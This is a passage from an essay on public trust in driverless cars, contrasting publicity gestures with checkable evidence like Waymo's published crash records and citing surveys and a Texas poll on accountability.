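Experience may raise trust, but the evidence for this is weak. Carsifu's *Americans don't trust self-driving cars, says US survey* says that people in cities with more driverless cars may trust them more. In an early AAA survey that Automotive Fleet describes, drivers whose cars had partly automated features were 75 percent more likely to trust the technology. AAA suggested that experience eases fear, but people who already trusted the technology were probably more likely to buy it. Researchers could test whether experience raises trust by offering free rides to a random half of a group of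 volunteers and asking all of them about Waymo by name, before and after.

### Evidence and gestures

Tate thinks that with customers and the public, the psychology of trust matters as much as how trustworthy the car is. The American Airlines flight with the company's president on board appealed to that psychology. Waymo's *From the road* (2026), which announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa could now hail a car, does something similar by quoting an airport director and the head of a charity for older people. Both can say how useful the service is but have no special knowledge of its safety.

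Something a company does or publishes is evidence of safety, rather than a gesture, only if it would have looked different had the product been dangerous. The airline's president would have boarded a 737 Max just as cheerfully if it had a fault nobody knew about, so boarding it was a gesture. The list of crashes that Waymo publishes is evidence, because more dangerous cars would have had more crashes and others can check the list against federal records. Waymo's website also quotes the chief research officer of IIHS praising the company for publishing the data. That praise alone would be another gesture, but IIHS also studied the crashes itself and published the unfavourable figure for Austin.

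Evidence of this kind may not be what the public most wants. Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reports that Texans support the idea of self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. A lower crash rate does not meet that demand, because it doesn't show who will be held responsible for the next crash or who can take the cars off the road.
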